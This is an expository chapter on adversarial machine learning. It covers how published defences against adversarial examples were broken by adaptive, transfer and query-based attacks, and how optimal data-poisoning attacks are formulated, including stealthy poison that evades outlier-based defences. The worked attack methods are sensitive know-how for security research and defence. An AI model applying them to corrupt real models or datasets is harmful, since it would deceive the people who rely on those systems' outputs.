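Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018, all without proofs and all tested by their developers against white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially. For four of the seven, the accuracies before and after were:

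| Defence | Data | Claimed accuracy | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding and adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as image quilting | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, a purifier | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. At an attack budget of about 8/255, combining it with adversarial training gave lower accuracy than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy. The combined defense was trained against an attack that the encoding weakened, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

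The two defences that did not mask gradients were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a variant of it. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one's accuracy below the claimed level.

### A correct gradient of the wrong objective

AutoAttack has since made many of these mistakes harder to repeat, but its objective assumes that any label other than the correct one is an error. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that break this assumption by adding a dummy class for every real class. These networks learn to label a clean image of a cat "cat" and a perturbed one "dummy cat". At test time, the system converts "dummy cat" back to "cat".

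Suppose that the logits are 5 for cat, 4 for dummy cat and 1 for dog. The ordinary margin loss rewards an attacker for raising the dummy's logit to 6, after which the system still answers "cat". With K real classes, and class y paired with dummy class y + K, the attacker should instead maximize

max_{i ∉ {y, y+K}} zᵢ − max(z_y, z_{y+K})

which is positive exactly when the final answer is wrong. DAWA lowers the real and dummy logits together, giving more weight to whichever is larger at the moment. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reduced the robust accuracy of three such defences:

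| Training method combined with dummy classes | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART, a variant | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training, another variant | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

The gradients of these networks were informative. Against the first defence, DAWA did better after three steps than AutoAttack did after 4,900. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients, but Square Attack optimised the same wrong objective, so it didn't expose the problem either.

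### Attacks without the target's gradients

An attacker who can't use the target's gradients can compute adversarial examples on a surrogate and hope they transfer to the target. High-confidence examples transfer best. Suppose the surrogate's decision boundary is 2.0 away from an image and the target's is 2.3 away in the same direction. A minimum-norm attack on the surrogate stops just past 2.0 and fails on the target, while PGD with a budget of 3 can cross both boundaries.

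*HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) uses a few queries to the target to make transferred perturbations smaller. It runs a fixed-budget attack on the surrogate and doubles the budget ε until the result fools the target, then searches between the last failure and the first success. If 4/255 fails and 8/255 works, it tries 6/255 next. Each trial needs one query, and the target only has to return a label.

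If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate its gradient. Let f be the gap between the two highest class probabilities, which the attacker wants to reduce. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual estimator:

ĝ = (1/m) · Σᵢ [f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)] / μ · uᵢ

The uᵢ are random directions and μ is a small distance. If a move along uᵢ raises f a lot, uᵢ gets a large weight. The estimate is noisy in high dimensions. With 3,072 input dimensions and 100 random directions, its cosine similarity with the true gradient is about 0.18 if f is locally linear. An attacker who repeats the process many times still makes progress.

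On average, the estimator gives the gradient of a blurred version of f, so it can work where the exact derivative is zero. In the rounding example, μ = 0.01 is too small to cross a jump, so the estimate is zero. With μ = 0.5, many queries cross one, and the estimate shows which way the score falls.

Random search needs even less information. Square Attack changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if it moves the model's scores closer to a misclassification. It only compares scores, so their gradient doesn't matter.

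A white-box attacker can also run black-box attacks, either by training a surrogate or by querying the model without using its gradients. The best white-box attack is therefore at least as strong as the best black-box attack with the same budget and objective. If transfer or random search succeeds on an image where PGD fails, PGD missed an adversarial example that exists.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

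Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of this pattern in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. They trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network outputs a label, sometimes chosen at random, and receives a reward only if the label is correct. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under 250 steps of PGD, compared with 5.00% for the same network after ordinary supervised training. Its accuracy on clean images was only about two points lower than the supervised network's.

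Their other tests removed almost all of this gain. The rows below use different attack settings, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable:

| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 13.58% | 13.73% |
| Square Attack | 11.60% | 11.96% |
| PGD examples computed on the supervised network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

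Zou and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between PGD's consecutive gradients. It was about 0.8 on the supervised network but about −0.2 on the other, so PGD's steps there tended to partly undo each other. PGD was allowed an ℓ2 distance of 7, which is 14 times the usual 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Failing on more than half of the images with such a large budget is suspicious even without the gradient measurements.

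They recommend combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training. Under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, this combination kept 36.27% accuracy, compared with 24.87% for supervised adversarial training. Some of its robustness is probably real, since it also kept more accuracy under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients (32.41% to 19.55%). But its gradients are still partly masked, because PGD on this network left 46.91% accuracy, while examples made on the supervised, adversarially trained network lowered it to 22.56%. No other group appears to have re-tested the combination.

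### Purification by diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at a time. A diffusion purifier adds enough noise to an image to drown out a small perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise. The attacker faces random noise and dozens of passes through a large network, and computing the exact gradient takes a lot of memory because the software must store the intermediate values of every pass. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure on such purifiers to these three problems.

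DiffPure, the best-known one, shows how much the result depends on the way the attacker computes the gradient. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA with averaging | 81.45% |
| AutoAttack with adjoint gradients (the original claim) | 70.64% |
| PGD with full gradients and averaging | 46.84% |

The adjoint method saves memory by reconstructing the intermediate values during the backward pass, but the reconstruction introduces errors. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) re-tested DiffPure with PGD and found the lowest figure in the table. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites this result beside the original claim. To get usable gradients with less memory, *ADBM* (2024) stores some of the intermediate values and recomputes the rest, while *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification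 from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) differentiates through a shorter denoising process that imitates the full one.

BPDA does badly here because the identity is a poor substitute for a diffusion purifier, which redraws much of the fine detail. A learned substitute did no better in a small test in *Keep It Real* (2025). An attack that used a second network for the backward pass left 69% accuracy on 100 images at 8/255, which indicates that its gradients were of no practical use. The purifier's developers had already reported 42.15% accuracy under a different attack at only 4/255. The same study also ran an attack that needed more computation, taking two days on two high-end processors. By a worst-case measure, only 14.1% of 64 correctly classified images withstood it.

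Newer purifiers generally come with stronger tests. *NADD* (2026) averages gradients over 20 draws and reports robust accuracy on 512 images. *TARO* (2026) includes tests with DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by perceptual similarity instead of an ℓp norm. DiffBreak reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% accuracy, while TARO's own purifier reportedly stayed much more robust. The 0.0% isn't comparable with DiffPure's 46.84%, because the two tests allow the attacker different kinds of changes. No one appears to have independently re-tested either new purifier yet.

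### Diagnostic checks

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reason. Each can reveal a problem, but its absence proves little:

| Warning sign | What it shows | Why its absence is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step does better than many | The iterated search is getting stuck | Both attacks may follow the same bad gradient |
| Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks | The gradients missed adversarial examples that exist | The surrogate may be a poor match, or every attack may have the wrong objective |
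| An attack with no limit on distance still fails on some images | The attack is broken, since it could replace the whole image | Success at a huge distance says little about the real budget |
| Random sampling finds errors where gradients find none | The gradient search failed | Random points rarely hit an adversarial example in high dimensions |
| A larger budget doesn't lead to more errors | The search isn't using the extra room | Accuracy can fall steadily and still be far too high |

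In the rounding example, a random point within the budget fools the model about 3.5% of the time, so a few hundred samples would expose the masking. Both features have to land in the right range, and each does so with probability of about 0.19. If thousands of features had to land in the right range, random sampling would almost never succeed.

Masking and real robustness can also occur together. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests that high accuracy under white-box attacks and fair accuracy under black-box attacks indicate a mixture of the two.

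Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a defence that shows none of the five signs of gradient masking but still relies on it. The defence adds noise to a network's weights or activations, and the amount of noise is learned during adversarial training. On 100 ImageNet classes, with perturbations of up to 4/255, a network without the noise kept 50.94% accuracy under ten-step PGD, and one version with noise kept 60.60%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. They recommend adding this averaging (EOT) to the checks, but concede that it won't catch every case.

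A warning sign of gradient masking can also be a false alarm. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked an object detector built from spiking neurons, which either fire or stay silent. Ten steps of PGD lowered its accuracy score from 0.528 to 0.042, while 100 steps of Auto-PGD, a stronger attack, lowered it only to 0.056. Kang and Baek argue that masking isn't the cause, partly because adversarial examples made on other models hardly transferred to this one. A simple explanation is that both attacks minimized the detector's total confidence, not its accuracy. Auto-PGD did this better, removing 89% of the detections, while PGD removed only 29%.

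Since no checklist is complete, Athalye and colleagues consider an adaptive attack a necessary part of any evaluation. Such an attack is designed after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how it works. DAWA is an example, and its change of objective achieved what thousands of extra steps had not. Athalye and colleagues also suggest combining many attacks image by image, as AutoAttack later did.

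### Do hidden gradients raise the attacker's costs?

Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Defenders can reply that this is true only if the attacker has the model. An online service reveals only its outputs and can limit the number of queries, so a defence that makes each query less informative could make an attack impractical.

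Javeri and colleagues tested a defence that leaves the classifier and its top label unchanged but alters the returned probabilities so that their slope points away from the direction that would help an attacker. They prove that if θ is the angle between the true gradient and the gradient of the altered probabilities, random search with very small steps wrongly accepts or rejects at least a fraction θ/180° of its proposed changes. Many of the angles they measured on ImageNet were near 50°, which gives a lower bound of about 28%.

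The defence reduced the success rate of Square Attack on CIFAR-10 from 99.38% to 30.71% in ℓ∞ and from 87.76% to 4.15% in ℓ2, with a cap of 1,000 queries per image. It is deterministic, so averaging the outputs of repeated queries doesn't help. Two attacks adapted to this kind of defence succeeded on 24.04% and 30.12% of ImageNet images. The ordinary ℓ∞ Square Attack had succeeded on 33.83% with the same network, so these adaptations seem to have added nothing. An adaptation designed for this particular defence might do better.

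This is good evidence that misleading scores slow down attackers who depend on scores and have few queries. The defence can't stop an attack that uses only labels, because the labels don't change. It also can't stop adversarial examples made on a surrogate, because an image that fools the original classifier also fools the defended one. The defence also distorts the probabilities that users receive, which differ from the real ones by an average ℓ1 distance of 0.58, out of a possible 2.

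Keeping the defence secret may not help much either. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, used averaged gradients through one public diffusion purifier to compute adversarial examples, then tested them on other purifiers based on filtering, compression and diffusion. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the examples succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, without any queries to the target. Every test used the same classifier, which the attacker knew, so the result applies to a service that hides its purifier but uses a public classifier.

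## Poisoning as a machine-teaching problem

All the attacks so far change an input to a trained model. A data poisoner acts earlier, and has to work out which training data will lead the learner to a model the attacker wants. In machine teaching, the general form of this problem, a teacher who knows the learner's algorithm designs a training set that makes the learner arrive at a chosen target model.

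### Two examples instead of a thousand

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a single-parameter classifier. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is positive at or above some threshold and negative below it. The learner may return any threshold that fits the examples, and the aim is a threshold within 0.001 of the true one.

- In passive learning, the examples arrive at random. With n of them, neighbouring examples are about 1/n apart, and the threshold could lie anywhere between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. An error of 0.001 therefore takes on the order of 1,000 examples.
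- In active learning, the learner chooses which numbers to ask about. A question about the midpoint of the remaining interval halves it, so ten questions narrow it to 1/1,024.
- In machine teaching, the teacher knows the threshold. If it is 0.3, the teacher supplies 0.2995 with a negative label and 0.3005 with a positive one. Every threshold that fits both is within 0.001 of 0.3.

For an error of one in a million, passive learning needs about a million examples and active learning about 20, but the teacher still needs only two. Zhu (2015) writes in *Machine Teaching* that passive learning "waits", active learning "explores" and teaching "guides". The teacher's advantage comes entirely from knowing the answer in advance. An attacker has the same advantage, having decided what the victim should learn.

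A training set that leads the learner to the target is a teaching set, and the size of the smallest one is the teaching dimension. It can be very small. For example, two points are enough to teach a support vector machine any boundary in any number of dimensions, if they are placed so that the boundary bisects the segment between them at a right angle.

### Attacker risk and attacker effort

A poisoner rarely gets to write the whole training set, and usually has to start from existing data D₀. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, put the attacker in the teacher's place and the victim in the student's. They write the attack as

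minimize R(θ̂) + E(D, D₀) over D in P, such that θ̂ minimizes O(D, θ) over θ

This is a bilevel problem, because one optimization (the learner's training) appears as a constraint inside another (the attacker's). Its parts are:

- **Attacker risk, R.** This measures how far the learned model is from the attacker's goal. With a target model θ*, it can be the distance ‖θ̂ − θ*‖. It can also be a strict condition, equal to zero if the model does what the attacker wants and infinite otherwise.
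- **Attacker effort, E.** This measures how much the attacker changed the data, for instance by the sum of the squared changes. A large change costs more to make or is more likely to attract attention.
- **The permitted set, P.** This contains every data set that the attacker is able to produce. It might allow changes to the targets but not to the inputs, or changes to at most 20 records.
- **The learner's objective, O.** This is the ordinary training loss, usually with a regularization term. The learner doesn't know about the attack and trains as usual.

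An attacker can't leave the permitted set, however much that would lower the risk, but will accept more effort if it lowers the risk enough.

Attackers can also limit one of the two terms and minimize the other, as they do with adversarial examples. Minimizing effort while keeping the risk low enough corresponds to a minimum-norm attack, and minimizing risk with limited effort corresponds to an attack with a perturbation budget. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker changes the targets of real data points, within a fixed total budget, to raise a regression model's loss on clean validation data.

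Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, call an attack "attractive" if it pulls the learner toward a chosen model and "repulsive" if it only pushes the learner away from the model it would have learned. A repulsive attacker doesn't need a target model, but the search is harder because the attacker must minimize the negative of a distance, which is not convex.

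### Why the general problem is NP-hard

No known algorithm solves every bilevel problem efficiently, even if both levels are linear and all the variables are continuous. Buchheim (2023) explains why in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations*. Suppose the upper level chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and the lower level responds with the largest y that satisfies y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x. Then y is the smaller of x and 1 − x. If the upper level also requires y = 0, x must be either 0 or 1. The continuous variable x now has only two possible values, and n such variables have 2ⁿ possible combinations.

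Teaching can be hard even for a trivial learner. Suppose the learner only computes an average, the target is zero, and the teacher has to select the training set from a fixed pool of numbers. The teacher then needs a selection that adds up to zero. This is the subset-sum problem, one of the two NP-hard problems that Zhu and colleagues mention as special cases of teaching. (Flipping labels within a budget leads to another, the knapsack problem.)

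These results don't rule out efficient attacks on particular learners. Mei and Zhu consider only convex learners and data that can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so they can replace the learner's training with the equations that its optimum satisfies and use gradients to improve the data step by step, though least squares doesn't require this.

### Least squares in closed form

Suppose that a learner fits a line with an intercept to inputs x and targets y, and that the attacker may change only the targets. The fitted slope is a weighted sum of the targets:

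β̂ = a · y, where aᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄) / Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̄)²

and x̄ is the average input. Since this formula already contains the result of training, the lower level disappears. An attacker who wants a flat line solves

minimize ‖δ‖ over δ, such that a · (y + δ) = 0

This is the same problem as the minimum-norm attack on a linear classifier, with the targets in place of the pixels and a in place of the classifier's weights. Under an ℓ2 measure of effort, the best change is proportional to a:

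δ = −β̂ · a / (a · a)

Under an ℓ1 measure, the attacker changes only the target with the largest |aᵢ|, which is the one whose input is furthest from the average. The change is −β̂/aᵢ.

Take the inputs (−1, −1, 2) and the targets (1, 1, −2). The average input is 0 and the squared inputs add up to 6, so a = (−1/6, −1/6, 1/3) and the slope is −1/6 − 1/6 − 2/3 = −1. Since a · a = 1/6, the ℓ2 attacker uses δ = (−1, −1, 2). The ℓ1 attacker changes only the third target, raising it by 1/(1/3) = 3.

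| Attack | Change δ | New targets | Squared ℓ2 effort | ℓ1 effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (−1, −1, 2) | (0, 0, 0) | 6 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 0, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | 9 | 3 |

Both attacks produce a slope of exactly zero, and each is cheaper by its own measure.

The attacker here requires a flat line. If the attacker instead minimizes the risk, now defined as the squared slope, plus 0.1 times the squared ℓ2 effort, the best change is 62.5% of the one that makes the line flat. It gives the targets (0.375, 0.375, −0.75) and leaves a slope of −0.375. Flattening the line further would increase the weighted effort term by more than it reduces the risk.

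### A century of ice on Lake Mendota

Mei and Zhu tried both attacks on real records from the Wisconsin State Climatology Office, which give the number of days Lake Mendota was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. Least squares gives a slope of −0.1 days per year, a warming trend that the hypothetical attacker wants to hide. Both attacks made the fitted line flat. The ℓ2 attack moved every point a little, as if pivoting the record around its middle, while the ℓ1 attack made one large change, to the last of the 101 points.

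In the closed-form solution, if the slope is exactly −0.1, the ℓ2 attacker adds 0.1 × (year − 1950) days to each year. This removes five days in 1900, changes nothing in 1950 and adds five days in 2000. The ℓ1 attacker changes only the year 2000 and has to add about 172 days to it.

| Attack | Largest change to one year | Total of all changes | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 days | 255 days | About 860 |
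| ℓ1 | 172 days | 172 days | About 29,500 |

Mei and Zhu suggest that analysts use such solutions to decide which data to inspect. Against the ℓ1 attacker, this means checking the extreme items, here the earliest and latest years. The advice is good and easy to follow, since 172 extra days of ice would stand out in any plot.

The ℓ2 attack is harder to catch. It still changes the first and last years the most, but nobody would notice a five-day change by looking at the numbers. An inspector would need a second source for the same winters and should compare the two at both ends of the century, because they would differ by at most a day between 1940 and 1960. The poisoned data would show too little ice in the early years and too much in the late ones.

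An attacker who expects the inspector to look for outliers would therefore choose the ℓ2 solution, even though it changes all but one of the years. An attacker who expects spot checks of a few random records might prefer to change a single value, because the checks would probably miss it.

### If the attacker doesn't know the learner

The formulation assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm completely. Mei and Zhu call this a strong assumption and offer it as a starting point. If the attacker is wrong about the algorithm, the attack can miss its target. For example, ridge regression through the origin, with a penalty λ on the squared slope, learns the slope xy/(x² + λ) from a single point (x, y). An attacker who wants a slope of 1 and believes that λ = 1 can supply the point (1, 2), but if λ is really 2, the learned slope is only 2/3.

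Zhu and colleagues point out that no finite training set can teach the exact target if λ is unknown, but an attacker rarely needs the exact target. The point (100, 100.01) also teaches the exact target when λ = 1, and it gives a learner with λ = 2 a slope of 0.9999, because x² is now much larger than λ. Such an extreme point would be easy to spot, so the attacker has traded stealth for robustness to the unknown λ.

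Zhu and colleagues describe several other options. The teacher can ask the learner for predictions and infer λ from them, or choose the training set with the best worst-case result across several possible learners. If the teacher knows nothing about the algorithm but can train the learner repeatedly and observe the result, it can still search for a training set without using derivatives.

The most common response is to design the poison for a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, designed their poison for an ordinary regression model and tested it on models with defences the attack had not taken into account. The poison often still worked, as described below. However, their attacker knew the training data and the type of model, so this is evidence that poison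 can transfer to unknown defences, but not that it can transfer to unknown learners.

Machine teaching can work on people even with a rough model of how they learn. In an experiment reported in Zhu's 2015 slides, people learned to sort items into two categories. Those who saw a training set optimized for a simple model of human memory scored 72.5% on the test, while those who saw random examples scored 69.8%, a small but statistically significant difference.

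### If the learner has several optima

The attacker also needs to know which model the learner will choose when several fit equally well. Suppose the attacker deletes the third of the three points above. The other two are both at (−1, 1), so a line of any slope through that point fits them perfectly. In bilevel optimization, the optimistic convention assumes that the learner picks the optimum that is best for the upper-level objective, which here is the attacker's, and the pessimistic convention assumes that it picks the worst. If the attacker plans on the optimistic convention, the victim's software may return a model that is worse for the attacker than planned.

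Regularization solves this problem. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) prove in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* that any positive penalty on the squared length of the parameter vector leaves logistic regression with exactly one optimum. The attacker still has to know the form of the penalty. With the two identical points, a slight penalty on the slope alone gives a slope of 0, while an equal penalty on both the slope and the intercept gives about −0.5.

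The attacker's problem can be non-convex even when the learner's problem has a unique optimum, so a gradient search over the data can end at a local optimum. Costa and colleagues note that Mei and Zhu did not prove that their attack on logistic regression was optimal. In Costa and colleagues' version, the attacker adds a fixed number of points with given labels and chooses the features that most increase the loss on the clean data. They gave this problem to a solver that computes the best attack it can find and an upper limit on the damage any attack could do, so an attack that reaches the limit is optimal.

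On eight data sets, their reformulation produced much tighter upper bounds than the standard one in the same time, but proving optimality remained difficult. They report that Guedes-Ayala and co-workers, who attacked ridge regression in 2025, could prove optimality only for toy examples. A poisoning experiment therefore usually gives a lower bound on the possible damage, and a better attack may do more.

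### If nobody agrees on the effort

The Lake Mendota attacks show that the choice of effort measure can matter more than anything else in the formulation. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues observe that researchers have no agreed definition of the risk of detection. They therefore treat the attack as a trade-off with an adjustable weight α between 0 and 1:

maximize α · (error on validation data) − (1 − α) · (risk of detection)

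At α = 1, the attacker ignores detection. The measure of detection risk depends on how far the poison lies from the line a model would learn from clean data. For a single added point at vertical distance r from that line, this measure is essentially proportional to (r² − σ²)², where σ is the typical scatter of the clean points. It is lowest at r = σ, where the point can pull on the line but looks like ordinary noise.

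They tested attacks of this kind against three defences on four data sets, including loan interest rates and house prices. One of the defences, TRIM, repeatedly searches for the subset of the training data that the model fits best and trains only on that. This works well if the poison consists of outliers, but with stealthy poison TRIM can throw out genuine points and keep the false ones. At α = 0.1, most of the defences made the model's error larger than it was with no defence.

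Each of these stealthy points does less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider it realistic to inject that many in sensor networks, where many identical devices share the same weakness and compromising another one takes almost no extra effort. This would be a poor assumption for a data set in which an attacker has to falsify every record by hand.

### The same mathematics for honest purposes

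An analyst can ask the same question as an attacker about data that nobody has attacked, namely how few records would have to be removed to change the conclusion. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024) reports that in many real regressions, removing a small number of points reverses the sign of a statistically significant coefficient. Finding the smallest such set is much harder than changing the targets. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) cites Moitra and Rohatgi's proof that the running time of an exact method must grow very quickly with the number of features. The learner and the goal are the same as in the lake example, so the difficulty comes entirely from measuring effort by the number of points deleted.

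The bilevel problem can also help to repair data. In *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018) assume that an expert has verified a few items, but too few to train a good model on. Their method, DUTI, searches for the smallest set of changes to the training labels such that a model trained on the changed data would label the trusted items correctly and also fit the changed labels. An expert then checks the labels that DUTI changed, which are possible errors.

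The three-point example shows how close this is to an attack. Suppose an expert has verified that the target is 1 at both x = 0 and x = 3. The learner then has to produce a flat line at height 1, and the change with the smallest ℓ1 effort raises the third target from −2 to 1, which is the same change the ℓ1 attacker made. Whether this change repairs or sabotages the data depends only on whether the trusted items are true.

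For regression, DUTI measures effort with the ℓ1 norm because the result is sparse, which gives the expert a short list. It starts with a weight on effort so heavy that hardly any label changes, then halves the weight repeatedly. Labels that change early go to the top of the list. For classification, it lets each label be a mixture of classes during the search so that it can use gradients.

Zhang and colleagues knew of no public data set with documented label errors, so they simulated errors. In one test, a neural network labelled blurred versions of 400 digit images and got 133 wrong. With 160 trusted images, DUTI proposed the correct label for more than half of the 133 within its first 200 suggestions. In another test, they flipped one peak of a sine curve, which made 24 of 100 points wrong, and placed three trusted points near one side of the peak. DUTI found wrong points across the whole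 peak.

Two simpler methods found only the mislabeled training items near the trusted items. One of them, the influence function, uses a derivative at the original labels to estimate how changing each label would affect the trusted items. It is a first-order approximation to a simplified version of DUTI and does not account for the combined effect of changing many labels together.

A test on loan decisions is less convincing, because the decisions counted as errors may not have been mistakes. Zhang and colleagues counted a decision as an error if it disagreed with a classifier they had trained on applicants over 25, which gave 96 errors among 340 decisions. DUTI ranked these better than the other methods did.

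The method also depends on which items the expert verifies. Trusted items in a region where the model is already right don't help DUTI find wrong labels. A model can also get trusted items wrong for other reasons, such as being too simple for the data, and DUTI then flags correct labels. DUTI has to retrain the learner at every step of its search, so Zhang, Zhu and Wright could handle only a few thousand training examples. *Provable Training Set Debugging for Linear Regression* (Zhang, Zhu and Loh, 2021) later added theoretical results, and *Interactive Correction of Mislabeled Training Data* built the idea into a visual tool.

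## Gradients through convex learners

The lake attack was easy to solve because least squares has a formula for the learned slope. Logistic regression and support vector machines have no such formula for their parameters. But if the learner's objective is convex, the attacker can write down an equation that the learned parameters must satisfy, and differentiate that instead.

### Replacing training with an equation

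Suppose that the learner minimizes a smooth convex objective O(D, θ) without constraints. The derivative of O is zero at the minimum, and convexity guarantees that any point with a zero derivative is a minimum. The attacker can therefore replace the training run with

f(D, θ̂) = ∂O/∂θ = 0

which turns the bilevel problem into an ordinary optimization problem over the data and the parameters together. If the learner has constraints, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions take the place of this equation. They attach a number, the multiplier, to each constraint. The multiplier of an inequality can be positive only if the solution lies exactly at the limit.

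Now let c be a single number in the training data. When c changes slightly, the retrained θ̂ has to move so that f stays at zero. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂c + H · dθ̂/dc = 0

where H = ∂f/∂θ is the Hessian of the training objective, this time with respect to the parameters. If H has an inverse, then

dθ̂/dc = −H⁻¹ · ∂f/∂c

This is implicit differentiation. It requires the trained parameters, but no record of how training reached them.

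Ridge regression through the origin is simple enough to check by hand. Take three training points, all at (1, 1), and a penalty of 1:

O = ½ Σᵢ (θxᵢ − yᵢ)² + ½θ²

f = Σᵢ xᵢ(θxᵢ − yᵢ) + θ

Setting f to zero gives 3(θ − 1) + θ = 0, so θ̂ = 0.75. The Hessian is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the derivative of f with respect to the first point's input is 2θ̂x₁ − y₁ = 0.5. The formula then gives −0.5/4 = −0.125. Differentiating the learned parameter directly gives the same result. As a function of x₁, it is (x₁ + 2)/(x₁² + 3), and its derivative at x₁ = 1 is (4 − 6)/16 = −0.125.

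The derivative is accurate only for small changes to the data. If the attacker moves x₁ to 1.4, the formula predicts a parameter of 0.70 and retraining gives 0.685. At x₁ = 3, it predicts 0.50 and retraining gives 0.42. Mei and Zhu therefore move the data a little along the gradient of the attacker's objective, project the result back into the permitted set, retrain the learner, compute a new gradient, and repeat.

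The attacker's problem is still non-convex after an equation replaces training. In the ridge example, f contains θx₁², a product of two unknowns. In logistic regression, the stationarity equation contains a predicted probability for every training point, and each probability is a nonlinear function of the parameters. Costa and colleagues treat the probabilities as free variables and add one convex inequality that, together with the other constraints, only the correct probabilities can satisfy. After a change of variables, the only non-convex parts left are products of two variables.

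A global solver also needs a bounded region to search. Costa and colleagues prove that, with N training points and a penalty of λ‖θ‖², the length of the learned parameter vector stays below √(N log 2 / 2λ) wherever the attacker puts the poison. For 100 points and λ = 1, the limit is about 5.9.

### Support vector machines

A support vector machine penalizes a training point if it lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The penalty is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y · score), and a constant C sets its weight. The KKT conditions give each training point a multiplier α between 0 and C, and the learned weight vector is the sum of α · y · x over all points. They also sort the points into three groups:

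- Points safely beyond the margin have α = 0 and don't affect the model. Biggio and colleagues call them reserve points.
- Points exactly on the margin have a multiplier between 0 and C.
- Points inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary have α = C.

The support vectors are the points with a positive multiplier. When the attacker moves a poisoned point slightly, the points on the margin must stay on it, so their multipliers and the model's offset adjust. This gives a system of linear equations, with one equation per margin point and one more for the offset. The solution is the derivative the attacker needs.

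The system is valid only while every point stays in its group. A one-dimensional example without an offset shows what happens when a point changes groups. Let C = 2, with one clean point at x = 1 and one poisoned point at x, both with the label +1. The learned weight w is then:

| Position of the poisoned point | Its group | w | dw/dx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Reserve | 1 | 0 |
| 0.707 to 1 | On the margin | 1/x | −1/x² |
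| 0.5 to 0.707 | Inside the margin | 2x | 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | Inside the margin, with the clean point on it | 1 | 0 |

An attacker who wants a large w should put the point at 0.707, where w is 1.41. At 0.8, the gradient correctly points left. But a step from there to 0.4 crosses two group changes and leaves w at 1, although extrapolating from the derivative at 0.8 gives almost 1.9. At 2, the gradient is zero because the point is a reserve point, which has no effect on the model even if it moves slightly. Every term in the general formula contains the poisoned point's own multiplier, so the gradient is zero whenever that multiplier is zero.

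Biggio and colleagues therefore begin with a point deep enough inside the margin. They copy a training example, flip its label, and move it in small steps of fixed length. After each step, they update the previous solution of the support vector machine instead of training from scratch. The method also works with nonlinear kernels, which replace the dot product between two points with another measure of similarity, because the gradient depends on the poisoned point only through these similarities.

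The experiments mentioned at the start, in which one digit added to 100 others raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, used the pairs 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. The attacker adjusted the added digit's pixels to raise the hinge loss on 500 validation digits. The error was still 2–5% when the added digit was only a mislabelled copy, so changing the pixels caused the whole increase. The optimized digits also looked more like their false labels. For instance, the lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1 became straighter.

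These results come from a few selected runs on small samples. When Biggio and colleagues added more points and averaged over many random samples, the error rose steadily with the share of poisoned points, but it varied a lot from run to run.

### Steering the learner to a chosen model

Mei and Zhu's attacker has a target weight vector and can alter every feature of every training example, but not the labels. The attacker risk is half the squared distance from the learned weights to the target, and the attacker effort is proportional to the sum of the squared changes.

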